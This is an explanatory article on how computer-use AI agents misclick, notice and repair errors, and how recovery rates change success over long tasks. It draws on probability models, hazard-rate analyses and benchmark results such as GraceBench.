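# Misclicks in long computer-use episodes: when agents recover and when errors compound

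## What is a misclick, and what can happen after one?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software through its graphical interface, using the same windows, buttons and menus as a person. It receives a screenshot and replies with a mouse action or keystrokes. To click, it has to turn an intended target ("the Save button") into a location on the screen, which is called *grounding*. Some clicks are *misclicks*, meaning they land on something other than the element the agent intended, such as the space beside a button, the next column in a table, or an icon that resembles the right one.

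An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the first screenshot until the agent stops or runs out of steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, collected recordings of people doing more than 22,000 tasks on their own computers. The recordings average 18.6 steps, and roughly six in ten actions are clicks, so an episode of that length gives an agent ten or more chances to misclick. If any misclick ended the attempt, the chance of success would shrink with every added step, but it need not shrink if the agent can notice the mistake and try again. Whether the agent can recover depends partly on the agent and partly on what the misclick did to the software.

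### The agent's loop

OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes the cycle in five steps. A controlling program sends the task to the model, reads the model's reply, runs every action in it in order, captures the updated screen and sends that back, and repeats until the model returns no more actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent guide for Claude models, calls the same cycle the "agent loop" and limits the number of rounds. The model outputs something like "left click at (412, 187)", and the controlling program performs the click.

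Within a round, the model usually writes out some reasoning before it commits to an action. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, put this as a product of two probabilities. If x is everything the model has in front of it (the instruction, the current screenshot, the history so far), z the reasoning and a the action, then

π(z, a | x) = π(z | x) · π(a | x, z)

The factor π(z | x) covers deciding what to do next, and π(a | x, z) covers turning that decision into an executable action, which includes grounding. For a click, this means choosing the horizontal and vertical position in screenshot pixels, measured from the top left corner. Some agents use a separate model for this step.

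Coordinates can also go wrong outside the model. Anthropic warns that developers who shrink screenshots before sending them must scale the returned coordinates back up, or clicks will land in the wrong places. The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click, so sample code in a newer OpenAI guide checks the target's position again immediately before clicking.

An agent does not always get a fresh screenshot after each action. Claude can return a click, some typing and a screenshot request in one reply, and the typed text goes wherever the click left the keyboard focus. Anthropic tells developers to halt such a batch as soon as an action fails, but a misclick does not stop the batch. The click took place, so the controlling program reports "OK" and the typing follows. OpenAI now recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts instead of issuing single actions, which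 can put even more steps between screenshots. Its sample instructions tell the model to check the screen after a short group of actions. A misclick as defined here is possible when a script moves the mouse by screen position, but not when it addresses the elements of a web page by name, because that requires no coordinates.

### Misclick, wrong element, wrong plan

Suppose an employee asks an agent to enter a taxi fare of 40 in the first row of an expense sheet. Amounts go in column B, so the right cell is B2. The agent misclicks if its reasoning reads "click B2, under Amount" but its click lands slightly too far to the right and selects C2.

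Now suppose the reasoning reads "click C2, under Amount". The agent has misread the column headings and chosen the wrong element, but the click landed where the agent intended. Or suppose the agent has misunderstood the request and sets out to fill in column C, which nobody asked for. Its plan is wrong, but it has carried out the plan accurately. In all three cases the log contains the same line, a left click at the same coordinates, which shows that the click hit C2 but not whether the agent was aiming there.

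Cai and colleagues make the distinction with three yes-or-no judgments: whether the plan is correct, whether the action is valid for the task and the current screen, and whether the action carries out the plan. The answers are yes, no, no for the misclick on C2, and no, no, yes for the wrong plan that was executed accurately. "Intention" here therefore means only the target the agent names in its reasoning.

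Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) apply the same rule when they label failures in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*. They count a failure as a grounding error only if the agent names the correct target in its reasoning but its action misses that target. If the agent names a different target, they classify the failure as a misreading of the screen or a planning mistake. In one of their illustrations, a click narrowly misses a menu item, which is a grounding error. In another, the agent enters a formula under Total Hours instead of Total Earned, which they class as a misreading.

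A model can name the right element in its reasoning and still click the wrong place, sometimes far from the target. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) gives examples of a model that clicks the wrong part of the right element, one that describes a sidebar entry correctly but outputs coordinates that don't match it, and one that names the link on the left but clicks a link on the right.

The boundary is less clear in practice than these definitions suggest. The model's reasoning may be vague ("click the amount cell") or missing, and a stated target is evidence, but not proof, of what the model was aiming at. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that tries to set double line spacing in a document and keeps clicking the buttons next to the right one. They label this "incorrect UI element", though it could as easily be called a grounding failure. They allow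 several labels on one error because a mistake often has more than one cause.

Automatic tests have a related limit. Wang and colleagues' offline benchmark counts a click as correct if it falls inside a box drawn around the right element. This test determines whether a click was correct, but not why an incorrect click went wrong. To identify a misclick, an evaluator needs the box around the element the agent *intended* to click.

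Most published categories are also wider than misclicks:

- The "action errors" in *OSReward* (2026) include wrong keyboard shortcuts and commands with invalid syntax.
- The "grounding failures" of Bu and colleagues include badly placed drags.
- The "execution gap" of Cai and colleagues includes an agent that announces a swipe down and emits an upward one.

*A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) gives the definition closest to a misclick, in which the agent's intent is right but its coordinates are imprecise. Error rates for the wider classes include other mistakes, so they are not misclick rates.

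### Four results of the same slip

What the stray click does depends on what happens to be at C2. The table keeps the agent's error fixed and varies the neighbour.

| What is at C2 | Result | What the next screenshot shows | What would put it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A locked cell that the sheet does not let anyone select | Nothing happens | The same screen as before | Clicking again, more accurately |
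| An empty cell for notes | The agent types 40 under Notes: a visible and reversible change | The stray 40, and B2 still empty | Undoing or deleting the entry |
| A formula that carries the amount into a running total | The typed 40 replaces the formula: a change that does not show | B2 still empty, but C2 reads 40, as it would after a correct entry | Undoing, or retyping the formula |
| A button that emails the sheet, bank details included, to an outside mailing list | The email goes out: an irreversible effect | Perhaps a short "Sent" notice | Nothing retrieves the data |

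A click that has no effect is harmless if the agent checks the screen before it types. If the agent sent the click and the typing together, the typed value goes into whichever cell was selected earlier. Wang and colleagues also observed that when a wrong action has no visible effect, an agent may predict the same action again because its input has barely changed, and it can repeat the action until it runs out of steps.

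Visible changes give the agent evidence of a misclick, but they can accumulate. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science work, describes an agent that had to arrange two spectra side by side in a program with several toolbars of similar icons. Its misclicks kept opening data grids it did not need. Each grid was a minor nuisance, but by step 40 there were 19 of them and the agent had never selected both spectra. It eventually ran out of steps.

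*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) represents the state of the computer at step t as a pair, s = (h, o), where o is what the screenshot displays and h is everything else, including file contents, settings and the formula behind a number. An action can change h without changing o. The paper's example is a configuration file that changes while the screen stays identical. In the expense sheet, the agent can see from the empty B2 that something went wrong, but not that the formula is gone.

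With the email button, the harm is done before the next screenshot arrives, so only a check before the click could have prevented it. Some harm is easier to repair than others, since a follow-up message can correct a wrong figure but can't undo a leak of bank details. An irreversible misclick can also be invisible to the agent, if the button sends the email without showing any notice.

### Noticing, repairing, continuing

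To recover from a misclick, an agent has to notice the error, then repair it, and then continue correctly from the state the repair leaves it in.

To notice a mistake, an agent must receive evidence of it and use that evidence. Anthropic's guide says that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, and suggests telling it to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the step worked. Some errors produce no evidence at first. Bu and colleagues define an "error horizon" as the smallest number of steps after a mistake at which it becomes identifiable. The horizon is practically zero for the misplaced 40 under Notes, but it may be long for the lost formula, because the running total looks right until somebody changes the fare.

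An agent that notices its error can still fail to fix it. Bu and colleagues treat awareness as a precondition for recovery and score it separately, because the agent must still make a new plan and carry out several correct actions. In the expense sheet, the agent might press undo once too often and delete the employee's name, which it had typed correctly. It might also aim at B2 again and hit C2 again.

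After an agent repairs a misclick, it still has to retry the step it originally intended, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent removes the stray 40 and moves on to the second row. The fare is still missing, because the agent's history contains the line "typed 40" and the agent has treated the entry as done. Bang and colleagues say stronger agents need both accurate recovery and reliable continuation from the recovered state.

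### Forward repair and state restoration

An agent can repair an error in two ways. In *forward repair*, it continues towards the goal from the wrong state. In *state restoration*, it first returns the software to its state before the error. Bang and colleagues use "recovery" only for state restoration and call forward repair "reflection"; here, "recovery" covers both.

In the case where C2 held the running total, its formula was =B2, and each cell below adds its own row's amount to the total above. The agent has typed 40 over the formula and sees that B2 is empty. The obvious forward repair is to click B2 and type 40. The sheet then shows 40 in both B2 and C2, just as it would on screen if no misclick had occurred. State restoration means pressing undo first to bring the formula back and then entering 40 in B2, which leaves the same two numbers on screen.

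The difference matters when someone later changes the sheet. If the accounts department corrects the fare to 35, the restored sheet shows a total of 35, but the forward-repaired sheet still shows 40, and every total beneath it is wrong by 5. Bang and colleagues use this idea to define successful restoration. The same later actions must lead to the same outcome from the restored state as from the original, and the visible screens must also match.

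Restoration is not always the better choice. If C2 was an empty notes cell, forward repair achieves the same result, because deleting the stray 40 and filling in B2 leaves no trace of the error. Once the email has been sent, restoration is impossible and the only repair left is a follow-up message. Restoration also requires a way to return to the earlier state. In a spreadsheet, the agent can use undo. A more drastic method is to reset the whole environment and replay every action before the error, but this takes many steps in long tasks and, as Bang and colleagues point out, is often impossible on live websites and operating systems.

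Which repair is better also depends on how soon the agent notices the error. If it discovers the lost formula only after filling in ten more rows, undoing back to the error removes ten correct entries, which it must then re-enter. Typing =B2 back into C2 would be much quicker, but the agent has to know that C2 held that formula, and its early screenshots showed only a 0 there.

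## What does the independent-error model predict, and what does recovery change?

Suppose the expense sheet has 50 cells to fill, each of which takes one action, and the agent gets any given action wrong with probability ε, the *error rate*. It gets the first action right with probability 1 − ε, the first two with probability (1 − ε)², and all n of them with probability

success = (1 − ε)^n

For ε = 0.05 and n = 50 that is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%. An agent that is right 19 times in 20 would fail to finish the sheet more than nine times in ten. This *independent-error model* makes three assumptions:

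- Every step has the same error rate.
- Errors are independent, so a mistake at one step makes a mistake at the next neither more nor less likely.
- The agent never recovers, so one wrong action ends the attempt.

The 5% rate is assumed for illustration and covers every kind of wrong action. To model misclicks alone, n should count only clicks, which make up roughly six in ten actions, or about 30 of the 50. With a 5% misclick rate and no other errors, the chance of an error-free episode would be 0.95^30, or about 21%.

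Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find the longest task an agent can finish with a given probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε)

With a 5% error rate, the chance of success drops below one half at the 14th step. With a 1% rate, this happens after about 69 steps, and with 0.5%, after about 138. Halving a small error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can manage, which is why Sinha and colleagues warn against judging progress by single-step accuracy. They compare their assumptions to those in a 2023 talk by AI researcher Yann LeCun, whose slides include one titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They use the assumptions only for intuition, and their own experiments contradict the assumption of a constant error rate.

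### Adding recovery

Now let the agent recover. After a wrong action, it gets back to a state from which it can try the step again with probability c, the *recovery rate*. Otherwise the attempt is lost. Call q the probability that the agent eventually completes the step, retries included. Either the first action is right, which has probability 1 − ε, or it is wrong and the agent recovers, which has probability εc and puts the agent back where it started, with the same chance q as before. So

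q = (1 − ε) + εc · q, which gives q = (1 − ε) / (1 − εc)

For ε = 0.05 and c = 0.8, q is 0.95 / 0.96, or about 0.9896. Recovery lowers the chance of permanently failing a step from 5% to about 1%, which raises the chance of completing 50 steps from 7.7% to about 59%. An agent that never recovered would need a 1% error rate to do about as well.

| Recovery rate c | Reliability per step q | Success over 50 steps | Success over 318 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
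|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9500 | 7.7% | about 1 in 12 million | 14 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.9744 | 27% | 0.03% | 27 steps |
| 0.8 | 0.9896 | 59% | 3.6% | 66 steps |
| 0.95 | 0.9974 | 88% | 43% | 264 steps |

Recovery greatly improves success at 50 steps, but at 318 steps an agent that repairs four errors in five still nearly always fails. Success over n steps is still q^n, where q is now the probability that a step either succeeds or has its error repaired. With any constant recovery rate below 1, success therefore still declines exponentially, but more slowly. The agent would need a recovery rate of about 0.96 to finish the 318-step task half the time, and a higher rate to do the same on longer tasks.

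The recovery rate c covers everything between a wrong action and the next try. An agent that notices 90% of its errors and repairs 90% of those it notices has a c of 0.81. Irreversible errors limit how high c can be. If one in ten wrong actions were irreversible, c could not exceed 0.9, and an agent that repaired all the others would still complete 50 steps only 77% of the time. The model also assumes that repairs leave no hidden damage, such as the lost running-total formula.

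### What recovery costs in steps

In the model so far, the agent can take any number of actions. Most tests stop an episode after a fixed number, and every repaired error uses up the wrong action plus any actions the agent takes to undo it.

In an episode that succeeds, the agent repairs on average nεc / (1 − εc) errors. For 50 steps with ε = 0.05 and c = 0.8 that is about two. If each costs two actions, one wrong click and one undo, the episode takes about 54 actions instead of 50. The average hides the unlucky episodes, however. If the limit leaves room for at most m repaired errors, the probability of finishing in time is

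(1 − ε)^n · Σ C(n + k − 1, k) · (εc)^k, summed over k from 0 to m

where C(n + k − 1, k) counts the ways of spreading k errors over n steps. With a limit of 60 actions, the result depends heavily on the price of a repair. At two actions per error the agent can afford five errors, and it succeeds 58% of the time, almost as often as with no limit. At five actions per error it can afford two, and success falls to 39%. At ten it can afford only one, and success falls to 23%. If a single error costs more than ten actions, the agent might as well not recover at all, because it is back at 7.7%.

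An agent can therefore have a high recovery rate and still fail because it is too slow, which a log would record as running out of steps. The agent with 19 unwanted data grids in the materials-science benchmark failed this way.

### Retries that miss again

The formula for q assumes that the second try at a step is as likely to fail as the first, whatever caused the first to fail. Whether that holds depends on why the agent missed.

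Suppose two agents each misclick 5% of the time. The first misses at random, so a second attempt at the same button also has a 5% chance of missing. If this agent notices each miss and retries once, it fails a step only when both clicks miss, which happens 0.25% of the time, and it completes 50 steps about 88% of the time. The second agent always hits 95% of targets and always misses the other 5%, perhaps because it mistakes one small icon for its neighbour. Retrying doesn't help this agent, so it completes 50 steps 7.7% of the time however many retries it gets.

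Both agents have ε = 0.05, and a test that tries each target once cannot distinguish them. The recovery formula is badly wrong for the second agent, whose misses are permanent. If that agent always notices and undoes its miss, c is 1 and the formula gives q = 1, but the agent will repeat the same miss until it runs out of steps. A mixture of random and permanent errors does less harm but still limits success. If half the errors are of each kind, 2.5% of targets are out of reach, and no number of retries will raise success over 50 steps above 28%.

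One agent's repeated misses of the button for double line spacing seem to be the permanent kind of error, and so do cases where an agent repeats an action that left the screen unchanged. A retry is closer to an independent attempt if the agent changes something, such as by typing the cell's address instead of clicking the cell.

Some indirect evidence shows how often repeated attempts agree, but it covers whole tasks and all kinds of failure rather than misclicks specifically. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has published results from many repeated runs of AI agents, mostly on software tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, which found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning that all the runs succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be unanimous.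 An agent that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average score suggests.

A computer-use agent may fail on an unchanged task it has already solved. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a study that attributes such failures to chance events during execution, ambiguous instructions and variation in the agent's own behaviour. Retries may therefore sometimes work, but the study does not show how much of a 5% misclick rate is random.

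### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The assumption of equal error rates matters in one case, but hardly at all when the rates vary between steps of the same task. If half the steps in a 50-step task have an error rate of 1% and half have 9%, the average is still 5%, and without recovery the agent succeeds 7.4% of the time, almost the same as before.

Now suppose instead that the difference lies between tasks. In half the tasks every step has a 1% error rate, perhaps because the buttons are large, and in the other half every step has 9%. The average over tasks falls much more slowly than the exponential curve for 5%:

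| Steps | Every task at 5% | Half the tasks at 1%, half at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 65% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 31% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 18% |
| 200 | 0.004% | 6.7% |

Each task alone still follows an exponential. The mixture is flatter because attempts at hard tasks fail early, leaving mostly easy ones. Of the attempts still going after 50 steps, more than 98% are on easy tasks, and the average chance of failing at the next step has dropped from 5% to about 1.1%. The agents have neither become more careful nor learned to repair their mistakes, though someone who saw only the average might infer either. Differences in recovery between tasks have the same effect, for example if some programs have a good undo function and others have none.

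### Half-lives

A prominent version of the exponential model uses time instead of steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., METR, 2025) ordered tasks by how long they take a person, and estimated the task length at which each AI agent succeeds half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that a constant *hazard rate* explains the results. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails in the next moment, given that it has not failed yet. If this rate is constant per minute of human working time, success declines exponentially with task length, and the length at which an agent succeeds half the time is its half-life, as with a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task would then have a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

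The tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, so the figures include failures of every kind and are not misclick rates. The reasoning also applies to misclicks, however. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, each of which the agent must get right, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

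The second half of that inference does not follow from the shape of the curve. An agent that recovers from 80% of its errors also has an exponential success curve, with a half-life of 66 steps instead of 14. A constant hazard rate can come from frequent errors that the agent mostly repairs or from rare errors that it never repairs. Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of transcripts, including 31 failed runs of a GPT-4 model, and thought that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

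The constant-hazard model fits the data only loosely. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figures, 15 minutes and 59 minutes, matched this within the margin of error. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the 80% length was only a sixth to a quarter of the 50% length. People also deviated from the model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the figure might be an artefact of averaging over people of different ability.

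Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant when k = 1 and declines when k is below 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, against 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than the length at which they succeed 50% of the time, and worse on shorter ones. He also warned that the data are weak evidence about high reliability, because the Weibull curve and METR's own curve fit about equally well, yet their estimates of the length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

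Zhao objects that a declining curve across tasks does not show what happens within a single task. The mixture of easy and hard tasks above is an example, and Ord had raised the possibility in a footnote to the half-life paper. Zhao proved that a family of declining curves, including any Weibull curve with k below 1, can come from tasks that each have a constant hazard. When he simulated such tasks and fitted a Weibull curve to the results, he got a k of 0.53, lower than the typical value for real agents. The gap between the 50% and 80% lengths does not settle the matter either, because Zhao calculates that, if METR's type of curve is right, a mixture of constant hazards can produce a ratio of four or more.

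Repeated runs help show whether the hazard changes during a task. Two runs at a 10-minute task expose an agent to 20 minutes of possible failure, as does one run at a 20-minute task. If the hazard is constant within each task, the agent is as likely to succeed in both short runs as in the one long run. This is still true when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided the mix is the same at every length. If the hazard declined during a task, the second ten minutes of the long run would be safer than the first, and the agent would be more likely to succeed in the one long run than in both short runs.

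Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose 95% interval clearly indicated a declining hazard. In the older of two data releases, the intervals for the five leading models indicated a rising hazard. In the newer release, they did so for three of five models when he compared runs from different batches, but for none of ten when he kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people. His test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent given the task's difficulty. Even a rising hazard could simply mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. To separate the explanations, Zhao recommends testing the same task at several lengths and deliberately inserting errors.

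### When one error makes the next more likely

One error can make later errors more likely, in which case the errors are not independent. The classic analysis is Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), which showed that when a system learns by copying an expert's actions (*imitation learning*), its errors can grow with the square of the task's length. The system has practised only in situations the expert encountered. A mistake may put it in a situation where it has no example to copy, and it may then keep making mistakes until the task ends.

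The expected number of mistakes over T steps is at most T²ε, because the chance of leaving the expert's path is at most about Tε and the departure can spoil up to T steps. For ε = 0.001 and T = 50, independent errors would produce 0.05 mistakes on average, while the bound allows 2.5. At 100 steps the figures are 0.1 and 10. The bound is a worst case, but real examples come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner must use its last output as its next input. Its formula gives about 1.2 mistakes in 50 outputs at an error rate of 0.1%, some 25 times as many as independent errors would produce.

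Recovery affects this result more than it affects the independent-error model. Ross and colleagues define u as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The task's extra cost is then at most uTε, which grows only in proportion to the task's length when u is small. For example, u is small for a misclick that opens the wrong menu, because an expert closes the menu and carries on, but large for one that discards an hour's work.

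However, ε must now be the learner's error rate in the situations its own mistakes lead to. A low u means a competent user could repair the damage, but the agent may not. The DAgger training method addresses this by letting the learner act, asking the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, adding those answers to the training data, and repeating. For a computer-use agent, that would mean practice on screens with a stray menu open or a 40 in the wrong column.

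Sinha and colleagues tested a different mechanism, in which the record of a model's earlier errors causes it to make more. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first turn right. Even so, Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

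To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were somewhat less accurate than at the start, an effect of the long input alone. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models stayed almost fully accurate with a long, correct history but still got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

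Suppose earlier slips stay in the agent's history even after it repairs them, and gradually push its error rate from 5% towards 10%. With c = 0.8, the recovery formula gives a 59% chance of completing 50 steps at a constant 5% error rate and 33% at a constant 10%, so the agent's chance lies somewhere between the two.

It is uncertain how far this applies to current computer-use agents. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not reason this way, deleting old turns from the history reduced the effect, though deletion is safe only if those turns contain no information required for later steps. The running-sum task also gives no feedback, whereas a computer-use agent often sees a menu or a stray number that reveals its error.

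Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of those in GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) resembled self-conditioning. They admit that judging which steps are correct in such tasks is subjective, and the failures include mistakes of every kind.

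In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". The evidence they cite comes from coding agents and a simulated business, not from misclicks. In one study, coding agents showed measurable warning signs before they failed, which a process without memory would not produce. In another, failures clustered at one stage of the task, after the agent had already found the right code. In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model got stuck in a loop in some runs and rarely recovered. These breakdowns showed no clear link to how full the context window was.

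Vending-Bench is hard to fit to the recovery formula because it suggests that c varies. An agent may repair nearly every error while the episode is going well and almost none once it has lost track of what it is doing. An average recovery rate would then be too low for the first case and too high for the second.

### Scoring that rules recovery out

Some tests impose the no-recovery assumption. An offline test shows the model each screenshot from a recording of a person doing the task, asks for the next action, and compares the answer with what the person did. The model's actions are never carried out, so if it misclicks on C2, the next screenshot still shows B2 filled in correctly. If the evaluator fails the whole trajectory at the first mismatch, c is zero by construction. With independent errors at a constant rate ε, the score over n steps will be (1 − ε)^n, so its steep decline with length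 is not evidence that agents fail to recover.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy does not account for self-correction, because it requires every step to be right. They think self-correction is promising where mistakes are easy to undo.

Offline tests can also overstate an agent's performance. They measure its error rate on the expert's screens, the quantity in Ross and Bagnell's T²ε bound, and so miss any trouble it would have on screens produced by its own mistakes. If the model is given the person's history, which contains none of the agent's errors, self-conditioning cannot occur. An offline score may therefore be too low for an agent that corrects its mistakes and too high for one that keeps failing after its first. For example, if an agent clicks C2, presses undo and fills in B2, a live test that checks only the finished sheet would pass it, but the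 offline test would fail it at the first click.

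## How often do agents return to a workable path after a wrong action?

An agent can carry on after a mistake in a live test, but checking only the final state doesn't show whether it recovered from a mistake or never made one. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of what happens in between. It introduced GraceBench, which has 169 tasks in ten Android apps for things like video, shopping, maps and music. The researchers ran eleven models on physical phones, giving each task once as a short goal and once with step-by-step instructions, for 3,718 runs in total. They inserted no errors, so every mistake was the agent's own. Each run was limited to 15 actions, and the tasks take about seven on average, including opening the app.

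### How GraceBench labels a step

Before the tests, Zhang and colleagues mapped each app as a graph in which every node is a screen and every edge is an action that leads from one screen to another. The ten graphs contain 2,909 screens. For each task they marked the part of the graph that leads to the goal, including alternative routes but leaving out irrelevant detours. An automatic evaluator then used a video of each step to match the screens before and after it to the graph, and gave the step one of four labels:

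- *On path*: the step follows a valid route towards the goal.
- *Stagnation*: nothing meaningful changes.
- *Deviation*: the agent leaves the task's part of the graph, or reaches a screen that the app's graph does not contain.
- *Recovery*: the agent gets back from such a screen to a valid one.

A *loop* is a stretch of repeated steps that make no progress, such as going back and forth between the same two screens.

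If a user asks for bus directions and the agent opens the restaurant listings, GraceBench labels that a deviation, and pressing the back button is a recovery. The label is the same whether the agent misclicked or chose the wrong icon, so the benchmark's figures cover wrong actions in general, not just misclicks. They also exclude misclicks that hit empty space, which count as stagnation instead of deviation.

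Recovery means returning to any valid screen, not just the one the agent left, so forward repair and state restoration both count. The evaluator compares only what is visible, so it could miss a setting that the agent changed along the way. The tasks stop before payments, orders and account changes, which excludes many errors that an agent could not reverse.

Because AI agents produced the labels, Zhang and colleagues had human experts check 3,487 steps, about a tenth of those with video. The experts saw five frames from each step but not the model's name, the automatic label or the outcome of the run. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.80 for deviations, 0.77 for recoveries and 0.87 for loops, so the labels are good but not exact. The check left out the two models built specifically to operate interfaces, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, because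 their videos were missing from the data.

### Most deviations end in a return

Agents returned to a valid path after 56% to 86% of their deviations, depending on the model and the instructions. Successful returns took about 1.4 to 2.3 steps on average, counting only those made within a 15-action limit.

In these results, a wrong action did not always end the attempt. Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.24% contained a deviation or a loop, and 537 (41%) contained at least one deviation. The overall success rate was 35%, but it would have been 20% if every deviation had ended the run.

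The share of deviations that end in a return is the nearest published equivalent of the recovery rate c. With the 5% error rate assumed earlier, return rates of 56% and 86% give success rates of about 32% and 69% over 50 steps. These estimates are rough because a return to the path does not guarantee a fair second try at the same step.

With detailed instructions, agents deviated on 31% of steps in failed runs and 9% in successful ones. Part of this gap comes from how deviation is measured, because an agent that leaves the path early and never returns keeps adding deviating steps until the run ends. About 65% of failed runs contained a loop, compared with 21% of successful runs with detailed instructions and 27% of successful runs with short instructions.

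### Returning and finishing

To see whether returning to a workable path matters for the outcome, Zhang and colleagues looked at runs where the agent first deviated within the first ten steps, and checked whether it got back within its next three decisions. They compared runs of the same task with the same instructions, in which the agents had deviated at about the same point and after similar progress. Agents succeeded in 25.9% of the runs where they got back within three decisions and in 12.8% of the runs where they did not.

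A strong model might be better at returning and at everything else, which would exaggerate the difference. A second analysis, of 2,230 runs, also adjusted for the model. A prompt return was still associated with a success rate about 10 points higher (95% interval: 6 to 14). Neither analysis could control for how bad the error was. An agent that opens the wrong tab can leave it easily and has probably lost little, so some of the 10 points may reflect easy errors instead of any benefit of returning. Among agents that returned, Zhang and colleagues found no clear link between the speed of the return and success.

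Returning to a workable path also did not ensure success. In 1,301 runs the agent recovered from every deviation it made, but only 408 of these runs (31%) succeeded, slightly below the average for all runs.

The limit on actions probably accounts for some of these failures. At the average speeds above, an agent that deviates and comes back to the screen it left uses roughly two and a half to three and a half actions, counting the wrong one. A typical seven-step task leaves eight spare actions, enough for two or three deviations, and the longest tasks leave almost none. An agent can also fail after returning to the path, by getting stuck or declaring the task finished too early.

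In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs on OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. Human annotators marked the step at which each run first went wrong. To return the agent to a workable path, the researchers replayed the actions from 144 Claude 4.5 Sonnet runs up to just before that step, then let the agent continue with its history but no explanation of the error. It completed only 20 of the 144 tasks and avoided its original error in only 31.

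The agent therefore usually made the same mistake again from a correctly restored state. The result would probably be better for tasks in general, since the agent had already failed every one of these. It also reflects wrong plans more than misclicks. Annotators attributed 110 of the full set of 204 failures, which includes failures by two other models, to reasoning and control of the task, and they counted grounding separately.

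### The most successful model returns least often

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 64% of the GraceBench tasks, more than any other model, whether the instructions were detailed or short. But it returned to a workable path after a smaller share of its deviations than any other model, 56% with detailed instructions and 58% with short ones. It also scored lowest on "recovery ability", which gives a deviation full credit if the agent returns after one step, half credit after two, and none if it never returns.

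By contrast, UI-TARS-1.5-7B repeatedly left the workable path and returned to it. It deviated on about half of its steps and returned from about four in five deviations, but completed only 10% of the tasks with detailed instructions and 15% with short ones.

The table gives the results with detailed instructions. Its last column multiplies the deviation rate by the share of deviations without a return.

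| Model | Tasks completed | Steps that deviate | Deviations with a return | Deviation rate × non-return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 12% | 56% | 0.053 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 7% | 69% | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 19% | 59% | 0.076 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51% | 13% | 70% | 0.041 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 19% | 81% | 0.037 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 33% | 16% | 78% | 0.035 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 27% | 21% | 80% | 0.043 |
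| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 23% | 70% | 0.069 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 17% | 33% | 82% | 0.059 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 10% | 51% | 79% | 0.109 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 7% | 40% | 73% | 0.108 |

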